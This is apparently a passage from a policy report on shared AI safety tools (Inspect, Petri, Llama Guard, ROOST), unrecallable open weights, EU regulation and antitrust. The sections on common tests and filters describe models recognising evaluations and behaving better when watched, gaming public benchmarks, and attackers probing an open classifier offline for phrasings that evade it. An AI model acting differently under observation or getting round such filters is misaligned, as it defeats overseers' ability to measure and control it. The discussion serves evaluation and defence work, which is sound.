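Petri runs on Inspect, a free framework for testing AI models that UK AISI published in 2024. Each Inspect test combines a dataset, a *solver* that gets an answer from the model, and a *scorer* that grades it. One example question is how to store passwords securely, and the expected answer is a strong hashing algorithm with salt (random data added to each password). The model may word its answer differently, so the scorer uses a model to judge whether the two match. Unless the user chooses another grader, the model being tested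 grades its own answers. Since models tend to favour answers like their own, this is a poor default for a serious comparison.

Many evaluators now use the Inspect framework. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, METR says Inspect is central to its evaluations, and more than 240 people have contributed code to it. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* says that Apollo, which tests models for deception, switched from its own framework to Inspect after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating work. Shared software makes it easier to repeat another group's test, but a scoring error in Inspect could mislead several supposedly independent evaluators at once, much as the averaging error in Transformers affected many training runs.

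Inspect is useful for more than safety work. AISI included most of the benchmarks that leading developers commonly report, so a company can use it to measure whether a new training method makes its model better at programming. According to UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), the package has the permissive MIT licence, which allows such uses. The leading laboratories probably gain very little from this, since they already have software for running benchmarks, but a new competitor would gain more.

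### Filters and moderation tools

Developers also share *content classifiers*, models that read a user's message or an AI's answer and decide whether it breaks a rule. Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, labels text as safe or unsafe and names the kind of harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, instead applies a policy that the developer supplies with the text, so a school and a games company can use different rules without retraining the classifier.

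ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that publishes moderation software for online platforms. Its program Osprey, which ROOST says originated at the messaging company Discord, applies automatic rules to activity on a platform. A rule might flag a new account that sends the same link to 500 people. Another program, Coop, queues suspicious content for human reviewers. It also helps platforms report material to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse (ROOST). The social network Bluesky uses both Osprey (ROOST) and Coop, according to Off Protocol's *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry*.

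These programs mainly deal with what people post, but a company that hosts AI-generated images has much the same problem. The programs are a better example of selective sharing than Inspect, because they make platforms safer and do almost nothing to improve an AI model.

### What common tests and filters miss

A developer can train a model on a public test until it scores well, even if the model behaves no better elsewhere. New scenarios help for a while, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70. Evaluators can also keep some tests secret, but then others can't examine or reuse them.

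A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in normal use. Sharing a tool could make tests easier to recognise, because the tool has a distinctive style. In a sample of messages that Petri's auditor wrote while posing as a human user, the word "curious" appeared 233 times as often as in real chats. Rewriting the scenarios and rejecting unrealistic messages reduced the signs that Claude models knew they were being tested, with a median drop of 47.3 percent. But some models never noticed the temptations in the more realistic tests because they were too well hidden, so a good score could mean only that the model had missed its chance to misbehave. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes a newer add-on that tests models inside real coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

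Services that use the same filter share its blind spots, so a second copy of it catches nothing extra. An attacker who downloads an open classifier can try thousands of phrasings without any company noticing and blocking their account. A phrasing that gets through may then work on every service that uses the classifier.

People who work in online safety have often avoided openness for this reason. ROOST replies that tools must be open for small platforms to afford and inspect them. That answer is more convincing for Osprey than for a classifier, because a platform can use Osprey's public code while keeping its own rules secret. A classifier's weights contain many of its decisions, so publishing them reveals much more.

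Adoption is also voluntary. Careful companies are the most likely to install a filter, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. Some developers try to build protection into the weights by removing dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that this worked for open protein models but might not survive fine-tuning (*Updates on AISI's work*).

### Why nobody can recall a release

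If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can add a filter or withdraw the model for everyone. Once it publishes the weights, other people have complete copies that work offline. The company does not know where those copies are and cannot change them, and deleting the original file does not affect them.

Copies of a model are also hard to find. A website can use a hash to find exact duplicates, but fine-tuning or quantizing a model produces a file with a different hash, even though the model may keep most of its dangerous abilities.

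Companies can't recall a model's weights once they are released, just as they can't recall ordinary open-source code. But when a library has a security flaw, its users usually want the repair, because the flaw endangers them. Someone who wants a model's help with a crime has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

A company can't take back a model once it has published it, so delaying for three months to run more tests preserves its choice of whether to publish. During the delay, however, defenders and researchers have to manage without the model, and waiting achieves little if another company has already released an equivalent.

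### Four places to apply a rule

A government or company that wants to influence thousands of developers could apply rules to the components they share. The available controls differ in what they can still do once copies exist:

| Control | Before copies spread | After copies spread |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting rules | Keep a dangerous file off popular sites | Make copies harder to find |
| Licences | Deter companies that could be sued | Allow lawsuits against users whom the owner can identify |
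| Secure defaults | Prevent mistakes by people who keep the usual settings | Protect people who install the new version |
| Staged access | Limit use to people the owner has approved | Delay later releases, but not control weights that have already leaked |

*Hosting rules* work best when most people use one site. In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. The model is an image generator trained on data from LAION-5B. Other users still had copies and could upload them again, so a removal like this mostly affects people who would have downloaded the file without much thought.

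Licence restrictions depend on enforcement. A large company may obey a ban on military use because its lawyers worry about a lawsuit, whereas an anonymous criminal will ignore it. Restrictions also make a component less useful to honest developers, who may not be sure what the licence allows.

*Secure defaults* need no enforcement. Since January 2025, PyTorch's loading function has by default refused to run arbitrary code hidden in a model file. Programmers get this protection by updating PyTorch, though they can turn it off. Such a default prevents many careless mistakes but does almost nothing to stop a determined attacker.

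In *staged access*, a developer gives a component to a small group first. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, releasing larger versions over nine months while it looked for signs of misuse. But if the early users receive the weights, one leak can end the process. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. Letting users run the component on the owner's computers avoids this problem, though a published description may still help others build a substitute. UK AISI has tested whether coding agents can re-create biological AI tools from limited information, which would weaken controls on access.

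### The EU AI Act

Article 25 of the European Union's AI Act requires a company that sells a *high-risk* system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components. The agreement must give the company the information and help it needs to comply with the Act. This duty does not apply to people who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The rules for high-risk systems had not yet begun to apply in December 2026.

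The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Article 53 requires providers of these models to keep technical documents, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider is exempt from the first two duties if it releases the model under an open-source licence and publishes the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence limited to non-commercial use does not qualify.

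This exception spares small developers much paperwork. It may also leave companies that build on an open model with less information than customers of a closed one, although they can examine the open model's weights themselves.

The exception does not cover models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate other models. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. By Epoch's estimate, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 fell below this threshold even though it nearly matched GPT-5. A fixed threshold becomes less reliable for identifying dangerous models as developers share methods that need less computing.

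Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That could end public access if the model runs on the provider's servers. A provider that has released open weights could stop distributing the file and tell users to delete it, but couldn't force them to.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers the security of software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. They must give an early warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours and, for an exploited flaw, a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

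Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to check the outside components they use, including open-source ones. If they find a flaw in a component, they will have to tell its maintainer and share any fix they have written. This could help with flaws like ShadowMQ, which developers copied from one serving program to another, although a company would still have to notice that it had the flawed code.

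The Act has lighter rules for an *open-source software steward*, an organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use but isn't its manufacturer. The PyTorch Foundation would probably count as one. Article 24 will require stewards to have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some exploited flaws and incidents. Authorities can't fine stewards for breaking these rules. Volunteers who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the Act.

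### Inventories for AI

The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to keep a software bill of materials that lists at least a product's direct dependencies. The list would show that a chatbot uses vLLM, but not necessarily which dataset or teacher model shaped its answers.

Cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries began to address this gap in 2025 with a shared outline of an AI inventory that would cover models and datasets as well as code. SPDX, a common format for software inventories, has had fields for AI models and datasets since 2024. In the earlier example, an investigator could learn from such an inventory that Cedar had trained on Alder's answers, but only if Cedar had listed them.

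### When cooperation becomes a cartel

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and section 1 of the Sherman Act does much the same in the United States. Publishing a test that anyone can use is unlikely to break either law. The risk rises if companies exchange secret plans, fix prices or agree to delay products.

Technical cooperation can go wrong when companies also agree to limit how far they will compete. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen met to develop a system that cleans diesel exhaust, but they also agreed not to compete by cleaning it more thoroughly than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. AI companies could make the same mistake if they adopted a common safety test and agreed to do no more than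 it required.

Some safety agreements may be lawful even if they limit competition. EU law allows an agreement that brings technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the limits on competition are necessary, and enough competition remains. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act prevents courts from treating joint research as automatically illegal and can reduce the damages companies might owe. Neither rule clearly covers a promise by the leading laboratories to delay their most dangerous models together. The laboratories would face less legal risk if a government ordered the delay, because they would be obeying a law rather than making a private deal.

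### Who controls the control points?

Rules applied through the shared pool can reach developers regulators don't know about. One change to PyTorch's default protected people in many countries without requiring them to apply for a licence or read a regulation. Popular hosts also have staff and automatic scanners, which most individual developers lack.

A host's wide reach also makes its mistakes more serious. If Hugging Face wrongly removed a model, thousands of projects could stop working, and small developers might have no comparable alternative. A host's corporate owner could also use safety as an excuse to exclude competitors. Published criteria and an independent appeal would limit this power, though urgent removals would sometimes have to happen before an appeal.

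Maintainers are another weak point, because a volunteer who has written a popular library may lack the money or time to investigate everyone who uses it. If the law made volunteers responsible for every misuse, many would stop publishing, and companies would depend on abandoned code. The EU's exceptions avoid much of this, but companies can still send volunteers long security questionnaires to satisfy their own legal duties. It would be fairer for the companies that profit from a library to pay for the work.

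Strict rules can also push files elsewhere. A developer whom Hugging Face rejects can publish on a Chinese site such as ModelScope or use file-sharing networks that have no owner. This matters less for a secure default, which people have no reason to avoid if it works well, than for models that people want because they are dangerous. It matters most for those models because the people who want them will go to some trouble to find them. The only reliable way to control such models is to control whether their weights are released, and a government can do that only for developers within its reach.
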